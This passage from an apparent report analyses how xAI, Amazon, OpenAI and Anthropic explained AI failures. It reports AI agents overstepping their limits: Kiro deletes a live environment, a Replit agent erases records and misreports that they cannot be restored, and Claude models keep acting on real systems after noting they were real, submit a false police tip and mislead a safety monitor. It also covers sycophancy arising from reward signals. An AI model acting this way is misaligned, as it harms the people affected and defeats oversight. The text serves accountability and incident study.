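But publishing the prompts did not reveal the cause of the next failure. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that "You tell it like it is" does not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published. The company updated that collection by hand, and the software had added the old lines somewhere else. An outsider who read the published prompt on the morning of 8 July would have seen only part of what Grok was following. Willison recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. To be complete, it would also need to include whatever the software adds afterwards. Renée DiResta, who had wondered in May whether publication might be "transparency theater", also asked for audit trails of what a chatbot posts.

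Outsiders can detect some hidden changes without the company's help. Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test that works only from a chatbot's answers:

1. Ask a fixed set of questions many times and keep the answers.
2. Ask them again later.
3. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the averages of the two batches are.
4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the batches many times. If random shuffling hardly ever produces batches as different as the real ones, something has changed.

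Researchers tried the test for prompt changes on Grok 4, using xAI's published prompt and a copy they had altered to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The test was right in all 50 comparisons, 37 with the altered prompt and 13 with no change. That is a good result, but it covers only one rather obvious alteration. The test is also so sensitive that even a typing error in the prompt can set it off, and it doesn't show who changed the prompt or why.

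xAI did not disclose who made the May edit or how that person got around the review. In July it did not explain why the promised checks had failed. Either reviewers had approved the update without noticing what it would do, or the new checks covered the prompt but not the software that assembles it. The first problem would call for better testing and the second for wider review.

### Whether the explanation wore out

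Coombs's "Velcro effect" predicts that each explanation would protect xAI less than the last. On 21 July sixteen members of Congress from both parties wrote to Musk. In their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), Rosen, Lankford and colleagues called the July posts part of a "pattern" and asked what checks xAI had introduced after its promise in May. thezvi was blunter: "Three (escalating) times is enemy action." These are critics' reactions, and the July posts were much worse than anything before them, so we cannot tell how much of the anger came from the earlier incidents.

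One unauthorised edit may show little except that an employee behaved badly, but after two in three months, the more interesting fact is that employees could still make such edits.

The letter also used xAI's phrase more broadly than the statement it cited. Rosen and colleagues wrote that the company had blamed the "unauthorized modification" for a May reply in which Grok doubted that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. The cited statement mentions one political topic, and The Decoder (2025) noted at the time that xAI had not said whether the Holocaust reply had the same cause. Even a name for one specific edit can become a general label when people apply it to other failures from the same week.

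### Later explanations

xAI's most useful statement came on 15 July 2025 and concerned its new model, Grok 4. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said, in order to agree with them. The first is a retrieval failure that the previous week's scandal had helped to create. Willison (2025) linked to the repairs on GitHub. One new line tells Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another tells it not to trust web pages about its own identity. Anyone could read both lines, ask Grok 4 the same questions again and see whether they had worked.

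In November 2025, Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" for Grok's absurd praise of him, according to PC Gamer. This explanation again attributes the behavior to users. People can look up the posts that prompted Grok's replies on X, but thezvi warns that a message to Grok can include invisible instructions, which a screenshot won't show.

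## Amazon's "user error, not AI", 2026

The "user" Amazon blamed for the failure was one of its own engineers. Musk also pointed to users when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", but he meant members of the public.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI coding agent, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents computing power to other companies. Kiro can run commands and change systems as well as write code. AWS launched it in July 2025 and sells it by subscription. On 20 February Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

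### What the two sides agree on

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Four people familiar with the matter said that in mid-December 2025 engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" (the set-up in which the service runs), and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

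| Question | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an interruption in December? | Yes, for 13 hours | Yes, a "brief" one; no length given |
| What did it affect? | A system that customers use | AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one region |
| Was an AI tool involved? | Yes, Kiro deleted the environment | Yes, by "coincidence"; no description of what it did |
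| Was there too much access? | Kiro had the engineer's permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| What was the cause? | Engineers let an agent act without intervening | User error, "not AI" |
| Was there a second outage? | Yes, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer | Not at AWS |

Amazon's post called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*), so Amazon was disputing which division had the problem. Amazon and the Financial Times also agree on most of what happened in December, and mainly dispute which part of it to call the cause.

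### Three safeguards that could have stopped the deletion

AWS controls access through roles. Any person or program that takes on a role can perform every action it permits. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them, with the same permissions. At least three safeguards could have prevented the deletion.

- The role could have forbidden it. Amazon described the role as misconfigured but did not say who had configured it. It may not have been the engineer who ran Kiro.
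- Kiro could have asked first. AWS told CRN, for *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that users choose which actions it can take. Amazon did not say whether the engineer had turned these requests off or had approved the deletion.
- A second person could have refused. The Financial Times reported that such changes normally needed another person's approval, but these did not. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

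"User error" would best describe a mistake in Kiro's own settings, because Kiro's users control those. Amazon instead attributed the error to the role. If an administrator had set up that role months earlier, "user" would be an odd name for the administrator.

Peer review, the only safeguard Amazon described in its post, was a change to company procedure. It would make sense even if the engineer had followed every rule in force at the time.

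### Why choose the explanation that attracts more blame?

In Coombs's theory, human error is preventable and attracts strong blame, while a technical error counts as an accident. Amazon attributed this outage to human error and did not apologise for it. By contrast, it attributed a much larger outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

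Amazon probably blamed user error partly because it sells Kiro. Customers who read that Kiro deleted a live system would wonder whether it might delete theirs. They would have less reason to worry if they read that one Amazon engineer had the wrong permissions. Coombs measured how much people blame an organisation, but here the product's reputation may have mattered more. Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, so its own staff were another audience for the explanation.

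Blaming a person also carried little risk for Amazon in this case. The outage affected a minor service, and Amazon said no customer had asked about it. Blaming human error also lets a company promise a repair, an advantage that Coombs's table doesn't include. Amazon can quickly require a second approval, but it cannot promise that a language model will never again pick a destructive solution.

These incentives don't prove that Amazon chose its explanation to protect Kiro, because it could have published the same words if it sincerely believed its access controls were at fault.

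### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon mainly argued that the same issue could occur "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepted that a person could have made the error, but pointed out that no person had made it in this case.

Both are right, because the Cost Explorer outage required permission to delete the environment and a decision to delete it. Amazon has a good practical reason to focus on permission, since limiting it protects against every kind of mistake. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a worse case. In July 2025, an agent made by the company Replit deleted records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies during a freeze on changes, and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore them. The paper identifies the agent's access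 to live data as the decisive issue, but it treats that access as a missing technical limit and doesn't call it user error.

Whether the AI mattered depends on how often engineers with the same permissions and the same problem would have deleted the environment. If almost none would have, using Kiro raised the risk, however broad the permissions were. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. It could test this by repeatedly giving Kiro and a group of engineers the same fault to repair in a copy of the system, then comparing how often each deleted the environment.

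### The same words in March

Amazon's shopping site failed for about six hours on 5 March 2026, in one of four serious incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

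Amazon replied that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and a "user error".

This explanation is less convincing than the December one. A person with excessive permissions could delete an environment without AI. In March, by Amazon's own account, the engineer acted on a false answer from an AI tool. The tool had relied on an old wiki page, just as chatbots had relied on old pages when they gave wrong answers about Arizona's ballot rules. The engineer might have misread the wiki without the tool, but the tool removed the chance to notice the page's age. Amazon updated its guidance in response but did not say whether it had changed the tool.

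The March statement was better in one respect, because it directed attention beyond the engineer. Amazon wrote that "our systems allowed" the mistake to have a broader impact than it should have.

### "Human error" as an older catch-all label

Investigators of plane crashes, hospital deaths and industrial accidents were arguing about the phrase "human error" long before the debate over whether chatbots hallucinate. Like "hallucination", the phrase covers failures that need different repairs, such as a slip of the finger, a misleading display, poor training or an impossible deadline.

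David Woods, Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker are among the best-known critics of the label "human error". *Behind Human Error*, which they wrote with two colleagues, argues that people judge an action to be an error once they know how things turned out. An engineer who lets an agent fix a fault to save an hour is said to have made an error only if the fix fails, though the decision is the same either way. Investigators work backwards from the damage and tend to stop at the first person who could have acted differently. Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* adds that a serious accident usually requires several small faults to combine, so naming a single cause is misleading. Dekker advises investigators to find out why the action seemed sensible at the time.

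Company policy may help explain why letting Kiro act seemed sensible. *Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) notes that in November 2025, a few weeks before the outage, two senior vice presidents had made Kiro the company's recommended coding tool and ended support for outside alternatives. But the public record does not show what any of the engineers knew. Amazon responded to the outage with peer review and a corrected wiki. Ginac observes that these remedies limit the damage from the next mistake but do not test whether anyone understood the system that failed.

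Amazon teaches its own customers much of this. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* describes its method for reviewing incidents, in which staff ask "why" about five times. If the answer is human error, they should "always ask why the human error was possible". Here is the method applied to December, using the Financial Times's account where Amazon has given none:

1. Why did Cost Explorer stop working? Its environment had been deleted.
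2. Why? Kiro's solution to a problem was to delete it and build it again.
3. Why was Kiro able to? It had an engineer's permissions, which were broader than expected.
4. Why were they so broad? Amazon has not said.
5. Why did no second person have to approve the change? Amazon has not said, though it has since changed the rule.

Amazon's public explanation stops at the third answer. Its internal review presumably went further, since it produced the new rule. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists a common mistake: identifying only human error, without adding training or automation to prevent it. Amazon named only the user, but it avoided that mistake in its repairs by adding peer review and training.

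Amazon explained an earlier outage much better. In February 2017 an employee mistyped a command and removed too many servers from S3, the AWS storage service. This was clearly a user error, yet in its *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* AWS blamed a tool that "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly", described the limits it had added to the tool, and apologised. When an AI tool deleted the environment in 2026, Amazon blamed the person instead. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2017 text was a technical report to customers and the 2026 one was a reply to a newspaper.

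Lorin Hochstein's blog post *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025) goes further by criticizing AWS's term. It appeared days after the Kiro outage, but the October outage prompted it. Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026) quotes his argument that the name implies incidents "occur as a result of errors", when working systems are full of defects that never cause an outage. The overly broad role may have been one of these defects until Kiro used it.

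One good objection to all this is that every action has earlier causes, so an inquiry that never stops at a person will not stop at a manager either, and nobody will be responsible. Another is that people do make culpable mistakes. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, make changes to his website, and it erased a database with years of course records. In his own account, Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He owned the site, chose the settings and could have kept the checks, so "user error" is a fair description. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Some of them may deserve blame, but if many people do it,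 the company also has to ask what its targets encourage.

### Accidents that come from a system's structure

The sociologist Charles Perrow placed the cause of some accidents even further from the individual. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. His leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

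The December outage only half fits the description of a normal accident. A deletion leaves little time to step in, but it is easy to see how an agent could cause an outage when it has permission to delete things and needs no second approval. The AWS employee quoted above called the outages "entirely foreseeable", and normal accidents are hard to foresee. The March incident fits better, because whoever left an old page on the wiki could hardly have predicted that an AI tool would turn it into advice that helped to break an online shop.

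A company can also use Perrow's theory to excuse itself too easily, by arguing that if accidents are normal, nobody in particular was responsible for preventing this one. Perrow did not draw that conclusion, and he thought society should abandon some technologies whose accidents would be catastrophic. A spending dashboard is not that dangerous, and requiring two approvals would probably have prevented this accident.

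### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people in automated systems can similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for failures over which they had limited control.

At Three Mile Island, operators made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also tolerated clogged filters for weeks. The headlines still blamed human error. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American news reports also focused on the pilots. The pilots had reacted wrongly when frozen sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect, but Airbus already knew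 about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, especially if the machine worked as designed. Kiro seems to have done so, because its permissions allowed what it did. Elish also contrasts the blame pilots get with the praise automated planes got when they were new. A 1986 news article on an early model quoted an aviation expert who expected its software to protect passengers from a pilot's "dumb moves". Amazon's statements have a similar imbalance. In *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, Goldberg (2026) credits autonomous agents with writing every line of a new product, whereas Amazon called an agent's involvement in the December outage a coincidence.

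Other facts fit her concept less well. Amazon never named the engineer, and no report mentions a punishment. The engineer may have had plenty of control, including the power to make Kiro ask for approval before acting. And since the "user" was an employee, the blame moved from a product to a department, and the responsibility stayed inside Amazon. A customer whose agent deleted a database would be in a weaker position, because AWS's claim that "Kiro puts developers in control" would then shift the responsibility to another company.

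Amazon's repair could turn reviewers into a new crumple zone, where they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who supervise automated systems, warns that restricting what supervisors can do may improve safety but leave them as scapegoats. A colleague who must approve dozens of an agent's changes a day, without time to understand them, will have approved the one that goes wrong. Ginac similarly argues that review is a real control only if the reviewer's understanding of the system is up to date.

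### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum asked why it is so hard to hold anyone accountable for harm done by computers. Elish lists the four barriers Nissenbaum found, and each applies differently to Amazon.

- Many hands. So many people contribute to a system that each can point to someone else. Here they include the engineer, whoever set up the role, the developers of Kiro and its underlying model, and the executives who pushed its use. "User error" picks one of them without showing why. One can object that Amazon employed nearly all of them, so the company is answerable whichever person was at fault.
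- Bugs. People come to accept software faults as a fact of nature. Amazon did not make this excuse for Kiro. Kaplan and Erickson came closer to it when they called their models' failures "a known issue".
- Blaming the computer. Amazon did the reverse, and some would say rightly. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that describing an agent as something that "decides" moves accountability onto "a non-existent subject", and that responsibility belongs to the people who configure it. By that standard, the reports that Kiro "decided" to delete the environment were misleading. But the same argument favours strict liability for firms and records captured by the system itself, neither of which Amazon offered.
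- Ownership without liability. A company can own and sell software while refusing responsibility for what it does. In December Amazon was both seller and user, so it bore the cost itself. With an outside customer, the contract and the courts would decide who pays.

Amazon has since moved towards less supervision. In August 2026 it released Kiro Crew, which lets several agents continue tasks such as investigating incidents "without active supervision", according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). If nobody is watching, whoever sets the permissions beforehand has most of the control. One of Kiro's own teams is careful about permissions. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) explains that 96.9% of its agent's actions only read information, and that the team can require approval for the rest. With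 that arrangement in December, Kiro could have proposed deleting the environment, but a person would have had to approve it.

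## Explanations that companies later revised: OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026

When a company revises its explanation of a failure, outsiders can compare the name it first gave the failure with what it concluded after investigating longer. OpenAI published a revision within days in 2025, and Anthropic took about six weeks in 2026.

### OpenAI's two posts about a flattering chatbot

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was far more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and had begun to withdraw it by Monday.

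The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and gave one cause: the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised better training techniques and system prompts, more guardrails, more testing by users and more evaluations. These fixes would suit almost any fault in a chatbot's manner. It also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, since one default can't suit 500 million people a week. That treats flattery partly as a matter of taste, but praising a user's terrible plan is a different problem from using a tone the user dislikes.

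OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with a much more specific explanation. In one stage of post-training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

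An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user wants to put her savings into a hopeless business. A frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 3 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The frank answer wins if only the primary signal counts. If clicks make up a third of the total, the flattering answer wins 7 to 6.3. The two answers tie when clicks make up a quarter, so a modest change in the weights can reverse which answer the training rewards.

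The longer post also explained why OpenAI had released the update. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up clicks, the same kind of approval that had probably pushed the model towards flattery, so a sycophantic model was likely to pass. No test before release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

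The 29 April post described a mistake in training. In the 2 May post, OpenAI admitted that managers had overruled a warning, which in Coombs's terms moves the failure from the accidental cluster towards the preventable one.

It also led to different repairs. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the figures looked good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether it publishes those lists, but they can't see whether a tester's doubts have stopped a launch.

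OpenAI did not say whether criticism had prompted the longer post. Willison (2025) had called the first post "relatively thin". He was delighted with the longer one, even though it was more damaging to OpenAI, and it reminded him of a good postmortem of a service outage.

### Anthropic's changing causes

During security tests in 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models acted without authorisation on the real computer systems of outside organisations. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for such cases after OpenAI disclosed one of its own on 21 July. It reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

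In its July report, Anthropic chiefly blamed the test set-up. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and an alignment failure is a fault in how the model itself behaves. Anthropic made this judgement in a list of differences between these incidents and OpenAI's, so it was also comparing itself favourably with a rival. As Amazon had with "user error", Anthropic attributed most of the fault to procedures rather than to its product.

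Yet the report contained evidence against its own label. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly wrote in its reasoning that its target was real, but it did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its next step would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's conduct "fall[s] short of ideal behavior" and that the model needed more training.

By 31 August Anthropic had changed its classification. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". The company examined those two issues in a longer assessment on 9 September.

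| Date | Causes named | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Chiefly the test set-up: an open connection, too little monitoring and no limits on where the models could look | Check and monitor test environments; work more strictly with outside testers |
| 31 August | The set-up, plus "motivated reasoning" and recklessness in the models | Block escapes as they happen; state the limits of each test; fix training tasks that reward cheating |
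| 9 September | The set-up, plus "biased reasoning" and "recklessness"; no single root cause | Test for both behaviours before release; expand alignment training; make monitors harder to mislead |

Biased reasoning meant that a model disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Recklessness meant that it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of its task. In July, Anthropic had inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. To test that inference, its researchers took the Mythos 5 transcript and did the following:

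1. They chose a point in the transcript and edited the evidence that the model had seen, to make it clearer that the systems were real.
2. They ran the model again from that point. If it had acted only because it took everything for a simulation, it should now have stopped more often.
3. They compared the results. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

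The researchers also showed individual pieces of that evidence, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of the model. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Both results suggest that the claim of being in a simulation was at least partly a justification for continuing. The model's internal activity supported this only weakly.

Anthropic then withdrew its earlier inference. "In retrospect," it wrote, "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". One of its automated monitors had the same weakness. When the researchers ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

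The assessment also weakened a reassuring part of the July report, which had stressed that the most recent model stopped once it identified its target as real. When the researchers repeated that run from various points, the model continued on most attempts, so the stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

Anthropic attributed the July error to its wish to disclose quickly. Outside scrutiny also contributed to the revision. While gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had also reported trouble with Mythos 5 in its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The institute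 had deliberately turned on internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain those runs. Anthropic did not say that this changed its mind, but its 31 August statement covered both sets of incidents and no longer treated them as mainly operational.

The September causes added to the July one. Anthropic still believed that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned. But isolating a test doesn't change how a model behaves if someone leaves a connection open again. When researchers recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, an improvement but still often enough to justify keeping the other safeguards.

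One repair addresses both the set-up and the model's reasoning. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If the model does have internet access, the instruction still applies, but the description would be false and the model would have to work out what else in the prompt is false.

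Calling the behaviour "recklessness" also leaves open how the model learned it. In the August statement, Anthropic suspected that the cause was training tasks that a model can complete only, or more easily, by cheating. During a review in the spring, it had flagged more than 10% of its training tasks for various faults. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, much as OpenAI's managers had overruled their testers. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, and in simulations that model misbehaved more severely than the company's released models. The experiment shows that such tasks can produce reckless behaviour, but not that they caused these incidents. In September, Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more frequent as training went on.

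### Self-protection or lack of time?

A first explanation may be incomplete because the company is protecting itself, or because causes take time to find. One test is whether the company already had the missing facts when it made its first statement.

OpenAI needed time to work out how several changes to training had combined, and even on 2 May it called its account an "early assessment". But whoever approved the release knew about the testers' doubts before 25 April. The people who wrote the first post may not have heard about these doubts, or may have wanted to keep the post short. The public learned only three days after that post that OpenAI had overruled a warning.

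The facts are more favourable to Anthropic. The experiments that changed its view took weeks, and it had not yet found the fourth incident. It published the most awkward evidence in July, promised to update the report if details changed, and was already discussing a review with METR. Its mistake was to classify the incidents before it knew why the models had continued. It could have written that a test had an open connection and that it was still investigating the models' behaviour.

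Both companies later disclosed damaging facts that outsiders could hardly have found alone, which is hard to explain if they cared only about their reputations. But both companies' first explanations were wrong in ways that favoured them. If haste were the only cause, we would expect some early explanations to make a company look worse than it deserved. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they include only companies that revised their explanations. Outsiders can mistake a company that never corrects a wrong explanation for one that was right the first time. Haste and concern for reputation could also both be involved, because a company that is unsure of the cause can choose the mildest explanation that fits the evidence.

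An early label can also stay in use after it is corrected. Anthropic had just withdrawn its claim about what the model believed, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which reported on the September assessment, still summarised the cause as "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

### "Unintended model actions"

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on milder cases from tests and from its own use of Claude. The title introduced another name, "unintended model actions". Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the security incidents.

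"Unintended" usually describes something a person did not mean to do, such as knocking over a glass, but Anthropic used the word for its own intentions. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's description of cases in which a model interacted with real systems "in ways we didn't intend". The word is accurate in that sense, but it describes only what Anthropic wanted. Its everyday sense suggests a slip, which poorly describes a model that meets a restriction and finds a way round it.

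"Unintended" is also a catch-all label. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had encouraged negative emotions "in ways that were not intended", and xAI presumably did not intend Grok to praise Hitler either. An engineer told only that an action was unintended would not know whether to rewrite the test, retrain the model or restrict its access.

Other words in the report, and in a summary of it, are more useful. The report sorts the cases into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have", a plain judgement on the model's conduct. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the limits instead of stopping. That explanation suggests a repair, which is to train the model to stop in such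 cases. Anthropic also thought that clearer limits in the test instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but noted that real users give ambiguous tasks every day.

Two weeks later, in its assessment of the British tests, Anthropic wrote of "unsanctioned actions", meaning actions beyond the intended scope of the test. An outsider can check whether an action was unsanctioned by reading the instructions, but only if somebody wrote the scope down, which nobody had done in the four security incidents from earlier in the year. OpenAI calls such failures "misalignment", which places the fault in the model. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) appeared on a research blog that has a section called "Misalignment Reports and Notices".

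A name for a failure cannot replace data on how often it happens. Rijo notes that the October report left out how many incidents Anthropic had found, how many transcripts it had read and how often the behaviour occurred. Even a rate measured in tests would not transfer directly to everyday use. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions less well in safety tests than in comparable real use.

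### The Philadelphia police and the late warning

The sensitive form was on a Philadelphia Police Department website where people can send information about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), a Claude model filled in the form during a test and wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," though it had none.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, two days before it published its report. The headline of CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) uses the department's own name for the event. "False homicide tip" describes what the police received and why it mattered to them, which "unintended model action" does not. Anthropic had not named the affected organisations, partly at their request, but the police identified themselves in a press release on the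 day of the report.

The police complained about the tip and, Fortune reported, called the two months it took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Fortune also reported that the tip had ended up marked as spam, so Anthropic's claim of minimal impact may be right about the murder inquiry. But the police could not judge that for themselves until October.

Part of the delay probably came from the order in which Anthropic searched. It started with security tests in July and only later moved on to ordinary tasks such as filling in forms. It found the first three security incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations three days later. The date its staff first read the Philadelphia transcript would show whether the delay was mainly in noticing the tip or in telling the police about it.

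## What courts have made of the warning that AI can be wrong

Kaplan and Erickson both called their models' false answers "a known issue". Some people harmed or insulted by such answers have sued, and judges have had to decide whether a company is less liable for errors it expected and warned about.

An early attempt to blame the chatbot failed. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. The chatbot's answer had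 linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not.

The cases that followed were about damage to reputations, and in these the companies relied more on their warnings.

### How ChatGPT came to accuse Mark Walters

In May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun news site and sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. ChatGPT eventually told him that the foundation was suing Mark Walters, a radio host and an old friend of Riehl's, for embezzling its money. Walters then sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

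OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the conversation from the chat logs. Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new chat and sent only a web link to the complaint. ChatGPT correctly replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl sent the link again with no other text, ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document and described a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. He asked again whether it could read the link, and it answered yes and named Walters as the defendant. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the real complaint had nothing to do with him.

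Three of the causes that "hallucination" usually covers were present in this one conversation.

| Cause | Evidence | What could have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|
| Stale knowledge | The model's training data ended in September 2021, some 20 months before the foundation sued | Newer training data, though only until the next new lawsuit |
| Retrieval gap | This version of ChatGPT could not open web pages | Web access, or asking Riehl to paste in the text |
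| Fabrication | ChatGPT made up the accusation and gave a case number that belonged to an unrelated case | Training the model to go on abstaining when a user repeats a request |

The accurate summary shows that the model could do the task when it had the document. Its first reply to the link was also right, and it would not have defamed anyone if it had kept giving that answer. The next day Riehl and Walters both repeated the same requests, and neither could reproduce the accusation, as we would expect if the model had been guessing.

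OpenAI's expert witness defined hallucinations as output "contradicting the source material". That definition fits an inaccurate summary of a document given to the model, but ChatGPT had no source material to contradict in the second chat.

### Why OpenAI won

Judge Tracie Cason had refused to dismiss the case at the outset, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her order on three separate grounds:

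- ChatGPT's answer was not defamatory. A defamatory statement has to be one that a reader could take as fact, and Cason held that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" could not have done so. Riehl himself had not believed it.
- OpenAI was not at fault. Walters is a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", which means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Cason found no evidence of this, or even of negligence, the lower standard that applies to private individuals.
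- Walters had no damages to recover. He admitted that the answer had done him no harm, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing, which Georgia law requires of anyone seeking punitive damages.

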